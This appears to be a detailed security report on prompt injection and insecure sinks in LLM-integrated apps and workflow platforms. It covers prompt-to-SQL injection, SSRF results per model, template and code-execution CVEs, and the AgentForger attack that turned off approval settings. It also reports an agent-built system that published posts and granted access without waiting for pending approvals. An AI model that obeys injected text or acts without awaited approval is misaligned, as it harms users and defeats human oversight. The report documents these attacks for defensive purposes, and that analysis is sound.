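Binding works only when someone has written the command in advance. Some applications have no such command because a model writes the SQL for each question. In 2023, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues named the resulting problem prompt-to-SQL injection in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*.

Researchers built a small job-listings site with a chatbot that used LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting models to other software. LangChain prompted the model to write a database query, ran the query, and gave the model the results so that it could write a reply. The chatbot's database account had full rights. With LangChain's standard prompt, GPT-3.5 wrote whatever query the user wanted, and a request to delete a table succeeded in all 30 repetitions.

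*Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) shows that restrictions written into the prompt can be bypassed. The model refused a direct request to delete a table, but complied when the researchers asked it to play a database assistant that could run anything. An attacker could also plant instructions in a job advert for the chatbot to read while answering another user. Hired testers found prompt-to-SQL flaws in all five real applications they tried. The researchers' own tool detected only 48% of the testers' attacks.

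The 2025 study tested LangChain and another toolkit, LlamaIndex. It did not test the low-code platforms Flowise and Langflow because they depend on those two toolkits to generate SQL. These platforms could therefore have inherited the same weakness.

The success rates are out of date. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models in April 2026 and none worked, although the researchers didn't try to improve the prompts. A model's refusal is still unreliable, because it can change with the wording of the request or the next version of the model.

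The stronger remedies limit what a query can do, regardless of what the model writes. The owner can give the workflow a read-only database account with access to only the tables it needs. A program can also parse each query and reject it if it uses an operation or table that isn't on an approved list. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into queries, likewise recommends read-only execution and validation of the output.

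A read-only account prevents deletions but can still leak every row it can read. Pedro and colleagues also rewrote queries before running them, had a second model check them, and in some cases loaded the data into the prompt in advance so that the model didn't need to run a query. They found that these defences were mostly effective but could be improved considerably.

### Web addresses and request bodies

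The refund workflow always calls the same address at the payment provider, so an email can't redirect that call. But suppose the shop adds a step to download a photo of the damage. The model extracts a link from the email, and an HTTP node running on the shop's own server fetches it.

That server may be able to reach things the public can't, such as an internal administration page. If a customer sends the address of that page instead of a photo, the server requests the page on their behalf. Engineers call this server-side request forgery, or SSRF.

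Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested it on an invented concert-ticket site. Its assistant had one tool, which fetched any address the model gave it. The site's administration pages accepted requests only from the server itself, and the tool ran there. The researchers gave seven models ten attempts at each of four direct attacks, typed into the chat:

| Model | Probe a port | Leak user records | Change records | Change records, with an empty reply |
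|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the seven models resisted everything, but Gemini 3 Pro, another recent model, changed records every time. The last column matters for workflows because it covers requests that take effect without returning anything. A node that ignores the reply would look the same whether or not it had just deleted an account. The ten attempts took place in one conversation, so each answer may have influenced the next.

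The researchers then added a list of permitted addresses to the model's instructions. This stopped all the direct attacks. It worked less well when a hostile review stored on the site claimed that the list had been extended to include an administration page. With the list added, this attack's successes fell from five in ten to none against GPT-oss, but rose from six in ten to all ten against Llama.

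The same list in ordinary code would have blocked the request, whatever was in Llama's input. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend letting the model name the event to look up while the application builds the address. Similarly, the shop could accept photo links only from a few named hosting services. The code has to check the address in its final form and refuse redirects to anywhere else. A firewall rule that blocks requests to internal addresses adds a second layer of protection.

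Text pasted into the body of a web request can change the request's structure, much as it can change a query's. Suppose the shop also sends the payment provider the customer's reason for the refund, and the builder writes the body as JSON with the values pasted in. A reason containing a quotation mark could end its field early and add a second amount, which the IF node never checked. If the builder enters each field separately and lets the software produce the JSON, the quotation mark remains part of the reason. As with the bound query, the shop could still send a well-formed request to refund the wrong order.

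### Templates

A template is text with gaps, such as "Dear {{ name }}", that a template engine fills in. Many engines can also evaluate expressions inside the braces, and some expressions can call functions on the server.

The flaw appears when an application uses a model's output as the template, which a builder could easily do by accident. The shop might ask a model to write a reply to each customer with a gap for the name, then have a template engine fill the gap. If a hostile email gets the model to include an expression the attacker chose, the engine will evaluate that too.

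Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite a documented case in which an application passed the model's response directly to Jinja2, a widely used template engine, so an attacker could run a command on the server.

To avoid this, the builder writes the template and inserts the model's text into a gap as data, so the engine copies any braces in the text without evaluating them. For the shop, that means a fixed letter with one gap for the customer's name and another for the model's paragraph. That paragraph may still promise the customer something the shop doesn't offer.

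### Code interpreters and the Flowise CSV agent

The first three remedies all treat the model's text as data. A code interpreter can't do that if its job is to run what the model writes.

Flowise has a ready-made node, the CSV agent, that answers questions about a spreadsheet-like file. The agent puts a visitor's question into a prompt, and a model responds with Python code to calculate the answer. Flowise checks the code against a blocklist of forbidden constructs, then runs it.

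Attackers could get past that check through a flaw catalogued as CVE-2026-70477. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-70477 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, a prompt injection could make the model write a malicious script that the blocklist didn't catch. The script then ran without a sandbox in Pyodide, a version of Python that runs inside a JavaScript environment. The attacker could run any code they chose with the permissions of the account that Flowise used.

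Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) confirms that the attacker didn't need to log in, only to send a message to a chat that used the node. The flaw scored 9.5 out of 10 for severity, although the same rating classed the attack as complex to carry out. Dre Cura of TrendAI Research found the flaw, and Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes such reports to vendors, told Flowise on 23 April 2026. Flowise fixed it in version 3.1.3, and Zero Day Initiative published its advisory on 9 September.

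It was the second such flaw in the same node within months. Cura and a colleague, Nicholas Zubrisky, had found the first, which Zero Day Initiative reported to Flowise in February, according to *FlowiseAI Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). That flaw also let a prompt get the model to write harmful Python, which Flowise ran without proper sandboxing. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-41264* lists 3.1.0 as the fixed version. The details became public on 21 April, according to GCVE's *GHSA-3HJV-C53M-58JJ* (2026). The new flaw, reported two days later, affected version 3.1.1, which already had the first fix.

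A blocklist is weak here because a program can do the same thing in many ways, and an attacker needs only one that the list omits. The attacker can ask the model to keep rewriting the script until a version gets through.

According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-70477*, Flowise's stricter fix rejects any code that contains an import statement, the usual way for a Python program to load extra functions. This blocks a whole class of scripts without having to list each dangerous one. But the check is still based on the program's text, so how well it protects depends on what a script in that environment can do without importing anything.

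For many spreadsheets, a safer design would offer a fixed set of operations, such as totals, averages and filters. The model would pick an operation and a column, and ordinary code would check that the column exists and do the calculation. Visitors could ask fewer kinds of question, but the platform would treat the model's answer as data again instead of running it as code. Where people need free-form code, the platform has to assume that some of it will be hostile and limit what it can access.

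The blocklist also checked only the code that the model wrote. Averlon's *CVE-2026-69255* describes another flaw in the CSV agent, in which the contents of an uploaded file went into Python without passing through the blocklist or a model.

### LangChain and the saved response

A dangerous sink may not appear as a step in a workflow diagram. For example, CVE-2025-68664, published in December 2025, was a vulnerability in the LangChain core library's functions for saving data as text that a program can load later.

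Programmers call these two operations serialising and deserialising. LangChain marks its own saved objects with the key "lc" so it can rebuild them on loading. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), the saving functions did not neutralise that key when it appeared in ordinary data. Anyone who got the key and a suitable structure into the data could make LangChain treat that data as one of its own objects.

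A model's response can carry such data in its fields for extra details, which an injected prompt may be able to influence. If an application saved the response and loaded it again, the loading step rebuilt whatever object those fields described. An attacker could use this to extract secrets, such as access keys, from the server's settings. BeyondMachines' *Critical LangChain serialization flaw enables secret extraction and arbitrary code execution* adds that an attacker could potentially run code.

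LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025). Escaping the key solves the problem because the key then counts as ordinary text when the data is loaded. This works for the same reason as a bound parameter. LangChain never needed a model's response to create objects, so its users lost nothing when it closed that route. Flowise couldn't do the same, because its CSV agent was designed to run the model's code.

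### Old bugs, or a source that defeats the filters?

Many security researchers would call all of these known kinds of bugs with a new source of input. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories for software connected with language models. It found that code injection was the most common weakness, and it found no coding weakness specific to language models. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) likewise treats models as a new source of untrusted input for existing sinks.

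Most flaws in this kind of software don't involve a model's output. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,888 flaws in 230 open-source components. Five researchers read the records and found 41 that an attacker could exploit only through a model. They left out doubtful cases, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

Those 41 are unusually serious, however. Just over half have the top severity rating, "critical". In 20 of them an application ran model-generated code or expressions, and in another seven it ran a model-generated query. Ma and colleagues argue that the usual categories hide what these flaws have in common. "Code injection" describes what happened at the point of execution but not how the code got there, so counting flaws by category was unlikely to reveal a new kind of problem.

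The route affects what a filter can catch. In a traditional attack on a web form, the attacker has to type something that looks like SQL or code, which a filter can search for. With a model in between, the attacker can ask for a table's contents in plain English and the model writes the SQL, so a filter on the incoming message has no code to find. Filtering the outgoing code is also unreliable, as happened with Flowise, because the model can produce endless variations.

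Ma and colleagues also had AI coding agents try to repair the flaws, using 20 combinations of agent and model. Their success rate averaged 10.8% lower than for conventional flaws. Of the failed patches the researchers analysed, 72.3% passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. This fits the difference between LangChain and Flowise. A repair is hard when the application is supposed to act on what the model writes, because blocking the attack can also block the feature.

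The old-bugs view is therefore right about any sink where the model supplies only a value. Binding, fixed templates and address lists in code work as well on a model's output as on input from a web form, because they don't depend on recognising an attack. The other view is right about sinks that run whatever the model composes. The traditional remedy of separating data from commands isn't available there, and a filter has to predict what a piece of code will do. The shop can avoid this harder case by writing its own queries and requests and letting the model fill in only the values.

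### Searching for paths from prompts to sinks

A company with hundreds of programs can't check each one by hand. Several research groups have built scanners that automatically trace a model's output through the source code to determine whether it reaches a dangerous function.

*TaintP2X*, a study by He, Wang and colleagues, scanned 4,772 open-source projects and reported 101 such paths in 75 of them (about 1.6%). Of these, 74 led to running code or system commands, 15 to reading or writing files, nine to web requests, two to emails and one to an SQL query. By the time the study appeared in April 2026, developers had confirmed seven flaws and fixed five. The remaining paths may include false alarms as well as flaws that nobody had yet looked at.

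The scanner also misses some flaws, finding 27 of 35 known ones in a test. Two earlier tools, LLMSmith and AgentFuzz, found 17 and 7, partly because they have to run each application and often couldn't set it up.

Any scanner has difficulty following data through a model call because the program's text doesn't show how the input affects the output. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* that two standard tools, CodeQL and Semgrep, lose track of the data there. Treating every output as tainted produces too many false alarms in a large collection of programs.

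Xu and colleagues instead sort each input by how much of it survives in the output. A model may copy a text word for word, summarise it, reduce it to a score or ignore it. Their method had an F1 score of 81.7%, against 47.5% for treating everything as tainted. F1 measures accuracy and falls if a scanner misses real paths or raises false alarms. The distinction makes sense for injection, since a score from one to five cannot contain SQL. Relying on it would be risky for branches such as the shop's, where one word can decide which action runs.

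The newest of these studies, *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), looks for paths to a set list of dangerous functions and adds evidence about the security context in which an agent's operations run. Its tool, AgentSecGraph, analysed 67 agent projects with 37,542 source files in under 51 minutes, so scanning at this scale is practical.

These tools read program code, but the shop's sinks are in a JSON file on a low-code platform. Even a version that could read the file might not flag the shop's worst mistake. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that found 40 of 42 flaws in the researchers' own test set. The scanner cuts its confidence in a warning to a fifth when it detects a bound parameter. That is sensible for SQL injection, but the bound query could still mark another customer's order as refunded.

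## What changes when the model writes the workflow itself?

In most of the examples so far, someone at the shop decided, or forgot to decide, whether the database step used a bound parameter. When a model writes the graph, its output determines that, along with the trigger, the refund node's settings and where, if anywhere, a person has to approve a payment. The owner then has to judge a workflow they didn't design.

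### What the builders produce and what they show

n8n Assistant can plan a workflow from a description, build it, test it and repair its errors. It works with the permissions of whoever is chatting with it, so it can't use a workflow or credential that this person can't. That is a sensible limit, but for the shop's owner it rules out very little.

When a node needs a login, a card appears in the chat, and the user selects an existing credential or creates a new one. n8n promises that the model never sees the secret. In recent versions, the model can read each credential's description and use it to choose between two of the same type, such as a test account and a production account. If the choice is still unclear, the assistant asks the user. If a shop accidentally swapped the two descriptions, it could end up running tests with real money.

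The assistant also asks for confirmation before it publishes or deletes anything. n8n advises users to review the logic, check the settings and credentials, and test the workflow with the input they expect. That test can miss security flaws because an attacker won't send the expected input. For example, if an owner tested the refund workflow with one honest email about a broken kettle, the test would succeed even if the workflow would refund the same kettle twice.

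n8n has a second tool for the same job. n8n's *Use AI Workflow Builder* describes how it chooses, places and configures the nodes, after which the user reviews the credentials and other parameters.

An AI program outside n8n can also create, test and publish workflows for a user by calling the tools listed in n8n's *MCP server tools reference*. The publishing tool requires only the workflow's ID, so whether a person can object probably depends on the program that calls it. From version 2.47.0, these tools can't change workflows on an instance that an administrator has made read-only.

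The testing tool substitutes sample data for triggers, web requests and any node with a credential, so a test of the refund workflow wouldn't pay anyone. But the other nodes run for real, including those that execute commands on the server or write files. If a generated workflow contains a harmful command, testing the workflow can run it.

OpenAI's Workspace Agents, a ChatGPT feature, builds an agent instead of a graph of fixed steps. The user describes a job, and the builder configures an agent that can run on a schedule and use services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1*, the user normally reviews the configuration, connects the tools, decides which actions need approval, tests the agent in a preview and then publishes it. Actions that change something, such as sending an email, need approval by default.

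### An innocent request, an insecure graph

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) surveys 142 studies of the security of AI-assisted software development. Jha and colleagues sort these systems into six levels by what a person still approves. At the second-highest level, the person reviews only the finished outcome. A shop owner who confirms that a generated workflow should be published is in roughly this position. Jha and colleagues warn that people with little programming knowledge may find it hard to spot flaws in what they create. They also cite research in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code but felt more confident about its security.

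*The Insecure Agent Workflow Layer* describes a flaw that would be easy to miss. In March 2026, a practitioner gave a coding agent running GPT-5.4 a specification for a customer support system that would sort tickets, announce incidents, grant access and reply to customers. The specification contained nothing hostile, and it asked for a review of posts to the public status page and an approval path for granting access. The agent built the system twice, once with CrewAI and once with LangGraph, which are both toolkits for programming agents. Both versions did their everyday work well enough to look ready for use.

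Both versions also created approval requests and then acted without waiting for an answer. In one run, the LangGraph version requested approval for a public post at 19:41:25 and published it four seconds later, while the request was still pending. The CrewAI version found a pending request for access, created another, and granted the access anyway. A manager checking the log would see an approval request beside each action and could easily miss that nobody had approved it.

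The app that supplied the data could return redacted records, but both versions always fetched the raw ones. In one run, the CrewAI version copied a dummy secret key from a customer's account notes into an internal chat channel.

The specification was partly at fault because it said that access grants "should support an approval path", and a program can arguably meet that requirement by keeping a record that blocks nothing. A shop owner's request would probably be even vaguer. The evidence is also limited, since one person tested one model on two builds of one system, and neither build used a low-code platform. n8n's ready-made approval steps pause a run, so a generated graph that used one correctly would avoid this mistake. But the model could still put the approval step after the refund, or on only one of two branches that lead to the refund.

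### Studies of generated scripts and workflows

In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (July 2026), Kahn and Hastings looked at small automation scripts of the kind an office worker might request. They asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for a script that collects product prices from a website, one that emails everyone on a list, and one that sorts new files into folders. Each tool got each request once, for a total of nine scripts. Anthropic's Claude Code reviewed the scripts and merged duplicate findings, leaving 17 classes of vulnerability, nine of which appeared in code from all three tools.

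Kahn and Hastings conclude that the risk comes from the type of task, not from any particular model. Nine scripts are weak evidence for that, and the review method weakens it further. They told Claude Code to list no more than five issues per script, and it found 45 in total, so every script reached the limit. A script with fifteen flaws would have had the same count as a script with five. The cap also limited each tool to 15 findings, so the similar totals of 12, 13 and 14 classes per tool are little help in judging which one writes safer code.

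The researchers acknowledge that a model's review is not equivalent to an expert's. They chose it because someone who generates a script with a model will probably check it with one. Some of the 17 classes are minor, such as leftover code that does nothing, but others, such as fetching any web address a user supplies, would be just as serious in a workflow. The study included no human-written scripts for comparison, so it can't show that the models did worse than an employee would have.

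A generated graph may avoid some of these flaws because its ready-made nodes contain the code for sending an email or updating a database, and the model only fills in their settings. But if the model adds a code node, it is writing a script again and could introduce the same flaws.

An older study, *On the effectiveness of Large Language Models for GitHub Workflows* (Zhang, Cherupattamoolayil and colleagues, 2024), tested something closer to a workflow graph. Three models wrote workflow files for GitHub's automation service, and they could produce files with code injection flaws. The paper illustrates this kind of flaw with a step that prints the name of the branch (a separate line of work on the project's code) containing someone's proposed changes. An outsider can choose that name, and the server may run part of it as a command. Putting the name in a variable first keeps it separate from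 the command, much as a bound parameter does in a database query.

In the study, GPT-3.5 and two smaller models, StarChat and CodeLlama, needed detailed prompts to produce the right workflow, but detailed prompts also made them likely to write files that wouldn't run. All three models are now long out of date, so the study is useful as history but not for predicting what a current builder would write.

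Neither study tested graphs from n8n Assistant or another low-code builder. A company could test its own builder with fairly little effort by writing 50 ordinary requests, each with one safety condition, such as "only once per order", and counting how many of the finished graphs enforce the condition on every path to the action.

### Hostile text that reaches the builder

A builder may read much more than the user's request. For n8n Assistant, the material includes text that outsiders can influence.

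| What the assistant can read | Who might have written it | What limits the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The user, or the author of anything they paste in | The user can read it first |
| Details of past runs and errors | Anyone whose email or form started a run | n8n sends only selected details |
| Web pages | The site's owner, or anyone who can post there | The assistant asks before visiting a domain |
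| Data from connected MCP servers | Whoever can write to those services | The user chooses the servers |
| Existing workflows | Colleagues, or the author of an imported template | The user's own permissions |

Troubleshooting is probably the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose a customer's email makes the extraction step fail, and the owner asks the assistant to diagnose and fix it. The details of the failed run may include the email, so the model could be reading a stranger's text while it has permission to edit the graph. The sender could have hidden a sentence in the email that blames the error on the $100 limit and recommends removing it. The owner would then see a suggested fix that seemed to answer their request. This attack could change the rule for every later email, whereas a hostile email in the attacks described earlier could affect one run.

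AI Workflow Builder avoids this route because n8n doesn't send past executions or credential details to the model, though it does send the current workflow and any mock data the user has loaded. For AI features in general, administrators can choose whether to send real values from workflows and executions. But n8n says access to workflow data is essential for AI Workflow Builder, so an organization that wants to withhold that data may have to build its workflows by hand.

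According to n8n, n8n Assistant also needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where it runs code, on servers that customers run themselves. The sandbox limits what that code can do to the server while the assistant is working. It doesn't make the finished workflow safe, because the workflow has to reach the real payment provider once it is published.

n8n Assistant can save a lasting rule from the chat, such as how to name nodes, and apply it whenever it builds something for that user. If hostile text got the assistant to save a rule, that rule could influence many later workflows. The assistant shows each saved rule on a card, so an attentive user could remove it.

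### The AgentForger link

In July 2026, Zenity disclosed a flaw in the Workspace Agents builder that let a stranger create an agent in someone else's ChatGPT account, an attack it called AgentForger. The victim had to be logged in, have access to Workspace Agents, and have already connected at least one service, such as Outlook or Slack. They then only had to click a link. The link led to the real chatgpt.com, so checking the domain wouldn't have helped.

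The web address could contain an opening instruction for the builder, which the page submitted as soon as it loaded. The builder then went through its normal steps without input from the user.

| Normal step | After the victim clicked the link |
|---|---|
| The user chooses a template | The link chose one |
| The user describes the agent | The link supplied the description |
| The user connects services | The builder attached services the victim had already connected |
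| The user decides what needs approval | The builder set Outlook to "Never ask" |
| The user tests the agent in a preview | The builder started the preview, which used the real accounts |
| The user publishes the agent | The builder published it and scheduled it to run every five minutes |

The victim had never approved this agent, but no new permission screen appeared because they had already approved each connection for their own use of ChatGPT.

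One of the two causes Zenity Labs identifies is an old web flaw called cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker gets a person's browser to send a request the person didn't intend, using that person's login. ChatGPT's ordinary chat page had a similar problem a year earlier. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes a link that could start a chat with the attacker's prompt, for instance to plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory. Tenable reported the problem in April 2025, and OpenAI added protection against automatically submitted prompts. The agent builder had no such protection, and the consequences there were much worse.

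The other cause is that the builder let a prompt change the security settings. The approval requirement was supposed to restrain the agent, but whoever wrote the prompt could switch it off.

Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June, and OpenAI fixed it four days later. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that OpenAI removed the part of the web address that carried the instruction, and that there was no evidence of abuse. The fix closed the route through the link, but neither Zenity nor TechRadar mentions a change to the builder's control over approval settings. If the builder still has that control, hostile text that reaches it another way might be able to use it.

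The same question applies to n8n Assistant's confirmation before publishing. A hostile instruction might make the assistant skip the confirmation if the model decides when to ask for it, but can't if ordinary code enforces it.

### A bad graph outlives the conversation

Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2* describes an agent that ran every five minutes, or 288 times a day. The researchers used those runs to give the agent new tasks by email. It mapped the organisation, found pay data and passwords, and sent colleagues a phishing message from the victim's Teams account. Closing ChatGPT straight after the click would not have stopped any of this. Each run had the victim's real access, and the platform treated the agent as something the victim had meant to create.

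A graph can do lasting harm without an attacker. Suppose the shop publishes the version without the once-per-order rule, and twice a week a customer who has already had a $38 refund writes again to ask where it is. If the model reads each of these emails as a new complaint about a damaged item, the workflow issues another refund. After 26 weeks, the shop has made 52 extra refunds worth $1,976. Each run looks normal in the log, and the owner may have long forgotten asking for "only once per order".

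Adding the missing rule or restoring an earlier version from the history changes only the draft. The published workflow keeps making payments under the old rules until the owner publishes the fix. In an emergency, the owner should unpublish the workflow first and then repair it.

n8n can list the differences between two saved versions, which makes a change easier to review than a whole graph. The comparison leaves out nodes that have only moved on the canvas, however, and moving a branch can change when it runs. A reviewer has to look at the canvas as well.

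It may also be unclear whom to ask about a strange workflow. n8n's *Understand account types* warns that an instance's owner can't see who created a workflow, although the newer tools reference includes an author for each saved version.

### Templates and community nodes

Importing a template is much like accepting a generated graph, because in both cases the user didn't design the workflow. A template hasn't necessarily been reviewed just because it is popular or published in a vendor's gallery, where Tang and colleagues detected few human approval steps.

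A workflow also loses its history when someone exports it and imports it into another account, according to n8n's *Follow best practices*. The new owner can't see whether an earlier version had an approval step that someone removed.

Templates can also bring in more access than a task needs. Zenity's forged agent started from OpenAI's own "Chief of Staff" template, whose default services included Gmail, Slack and Teams. Those defaults suit an assistant that manages someone's whole working day, but an agent that only reads one mailbox doesn't need them all. Anyone who starts from a template should check which services it connects to as well as what it does.

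Community nodes, which people outside n8n write and share, are harder to review. The graph shows a community node's name and settings, but not the code its behaviour depends on. Even if a model or a person connects such a node correctly, it could still send every customer's email to the node's author. To review that workflow properly, the shop would need someone to read the node's code and reread it after every update.

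## Why do flaws in the platform itself matter so much?

An attacker who emails the refund workflow has to manipulate a model, and each email can gain them a refund of less than $100. An attacker who can run code on the shop's n8n server can bypass both the model and the limit, because the server holds the logins for the support inbox, the payment provider, the order database, the staff chat and the model provider. With those, the attacker could read every complaint, copy the customer records and request refunds of any size. The IF node wouldn't stop these refunds, because the requests wouldn't pass through the workflow.

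### An interpreter that holds the keys

A workflow platform has to run what its users write, including graphs, expressions and often custom code. Langflow goes further than most. Indusface's *CVE-2026-0768* (2026) explains that users write Langflow's components in Python and the platform is supposed to execute whatever they contain. A graph sent to Langflow can therefore contain a program, so anyone who can submit or edit a graph may be able to run code on the server.

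The platform's server can decrypt every stored credential, so encryption doesn't protect them from someone who controls that server. Storing the credentials in one place is part of what makes these platforms useful, since a workflow that connects five services needs access to all five.

*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) classified 529 flaws in 77 open-source projects used to build or run language models, and counted only 24 (4.5%) as failures to check a model's output. None of the flaws in the table below involve a model's output.

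| Flaw | What the attacker supplies | What access the attacker needs | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | Code submitted for a check | A connection to the server | 1.3.0 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | A graph with code in its nodes | A connection to a public workflow | 1.9.0 |
| n8n, two sandbox escapes | A workflow | An account that can build workflows | 2.4.0 |
| Flowise, CVE-2025-59528 | A node's configuration | A way to submit that configuration | 3.0.6 |

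### Langflow: two routes to the same function

Langflow lets users test a piece of code before adding it to a workflow. Before version 1.3.0, the part of the server that handled these tests didn't require a login. It passed the submitted code to `exec()`, a Python function that runs text as a program, so anyone who could reach a Langflow server could run code on it. The security company Horizon3, which found the flaw, warns in its advisory, *H3 2025 0025*, that an attacker could also get into any data source connected to the server. Sunkavally (2025) published the details in *Unsafe at Any Speed* in April 2025 because someone else had already released an exploit.

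Langflow fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-3248, by requiring a login for the code test. A second flaw, CVE-2026-33017, led to the same `exec()` call through a part of Langflow that can't require a login.

Langflow's users can make a workflow public, for example to put a chatbot on a website whose visitors don't have Langflow accounts. The request that builds a public workflow had an optional field for graph data. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), Langflow used any graph sent in that field instead of the owner's stored one, and ran the Python in its nodes without a sandbox. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), a copy of the full advisory, adds that the code ran while Langflow was still building the graph. An approval step in the owner's workflow would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker's code ran before any workflow started.

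Aviral Srivastava, who reported the flaw in February 2026, said the earlier fix of requiring a login wouldn't work here because it would break public workflows (quoted in The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw*, 2026). He recommended removing the optional field, so that visitors could only run the graph the owner had saved.

OSV's copy of the advisory describes a default setting that gave any visitor administrator access without a password. The setting is convenient on a laptop that only its owner uses. But on a server open to the internet, it would probably have let strangers past the login check that Langflow added in 2025.

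#### The first 20 hours

The advisory for the second flaw appeared at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026. Within hours, the cloud security company Sysdig set up vulnerable Langflow servers as decoys. Its *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) records the first attack at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours after the advisory. Attackers could have reached a real server earlier without Sysdig seeing it.

The attackers may have had much less to work out than Sysdig's account suggests. Sysdig says no public exploit code existed at the time and that the attackers worked from the advisory's description. But OSV's copy of the advisory contains a complete working demonstration, and its record shows no changes after 20:16 on the evening of publication.

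Organisations take a median of about 20 days to install a patch, according to Sysdig, but attackers exploited the Langflow flaw in less than one. On 25 March the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal agencies until 8 April to deal with it.

There seem to have been few attackers, possibly only two people or groups. Sysdig saw attacks from six internet addresses in 48 hours. Four sent the same test code, probably for one operator, and the other two sent stolen data to the same server.

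### n8n: two ways out of the sandbox

n8n has a sandbox that is supposed to keep the code in a workflow away from the rest of the server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Critical Flaws in n8n AI Workflow Automation Platform Allow Complete Takeover* (2026) reports that the security company Pillar Security found two ways out of it. Each had the maximum severity score of 10. Any logged-in user who could build a workflow could take control of the server and steal every stored credential.

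n8n's own software enforces its rules about who may use which login, so someone who got out could ignore them. A junior employee with permission to build a workflow for meeting reminders could have taken the finance team's payment credential. On n8n's cloud service, an attacker with one compromised account could potentially have reached other customers' data.

Pillar Security warns that an attacker who controlled the server could read and change the messages between workflows and their models while everything appeared to work normally. In the refund workflow, the attacker could change the extraction step's answers without sending an email.

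n8n patched the first flaw, and within 24 hours of that patch a second one turned up that got around it. Version 2.4.0, released in January 2026, fixed both. Pillar Security also told customers to replace n8n's encryption key and all their stored credentials, since an upgrade doesn't take back a password that someone has already copied.

GitLab's *Critical remote code execution in vm2, a widely used Node.js sandbox library* helps explain why such fixes often don't last. vm2 is a different product that lets a JavaScript program run code it doesn't trust. It gives that code an imitation of the normal environment and tries to block every way back to the real one. A single gap defeats the protection, but the sandbox still looks fine to the developer who installed it. GitLab found such a gap in a configuration taken straight from vm2's instructions. Because vm2 has had so many escapes, GitLab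 recommends running untrusted code in a separate process or container instead.

The two n8n flaws required an account, so the likely attackers were employees and people who had stolen an employee's password. Other n8n flaws from the same winter didn't require one. The security-testing site Pentest-Tools lists CVE-2026-21858 ("Ni8mare") as a way to run code without logging in (*n8n*, 2026). Another of its entries, *n8n &lt; 1.123.22* (2026), covers a flaw in n8n's form node that let outsiders submit text for n8n to evaluate as an expression. If the shop had replaced its inbox with a public complaints form, that flaw could have let a customer attack n8n itself, regardless of how the model interpreted the complaint.

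### Flowise: a configuration field that ran as code

Flowise's CustomMCP node connects an agent to outside tools through MCP, using a configuration that the user enters in a field. Version 3.0.5 ran the contents of this field as JavaScript without checking them, so an attacker could enter code that accessed the server's files and ran system commands. TechRadar's *Top open source AI platform Flowise hit by maximum-level security issue* reports that the flaw, CVE-2025-59528, became public in September 2025 and that version 3.0.6 fixed it.

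This flaw was easier to avoid than Langflow's, because a configuration usually consists of names, addresses and options, which a program can read without running any code. Flowise's CSV agent is a harder case, because its flaw, CVE-2026-70477, involved code that Flowise had prompted a model to write.

The security company VulnCheck first saw an attack on the CustomMCP flaw more than six months after the fix. The attack came from a single Starlink address.

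### Attacks on Langflow since the summer

Attackers' interest in Langflow has grown sharply. Before 2026, VulnCheck knew of only one exploited Langflow flaw. By the end of August 2026, it knew of 11 more, according to SecurityWeek (2026).

One of them, CVE-2026-9198, prompted CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026), a government alert dated 6 August. Field Effect (2026) describes the flaw as a chain of two weaknesses. The first lets an attacker bypass the login and gain administrator rights, and the second lets the attacker run code.

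Another Langflow flaw let a stranger read files from the server. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports requests matching this attack from 275 internet addresses between 19 and 31 August. The readable files include the key that Langflow uses to sign its login tokens. An attacker with that key could forge a login even after the owner had installed the fix, so CrowdSec advises owners to upgrade and then replace the key.

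The attacks reported in September used CVE-2026-0768. Researchers reported this flaw in July 2025, and it became public in January 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* (2026). Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* (2026) dates the first attacks to 29 August. By 1 September, decoys had recorded 360 attempts from roughly 20 addresses.

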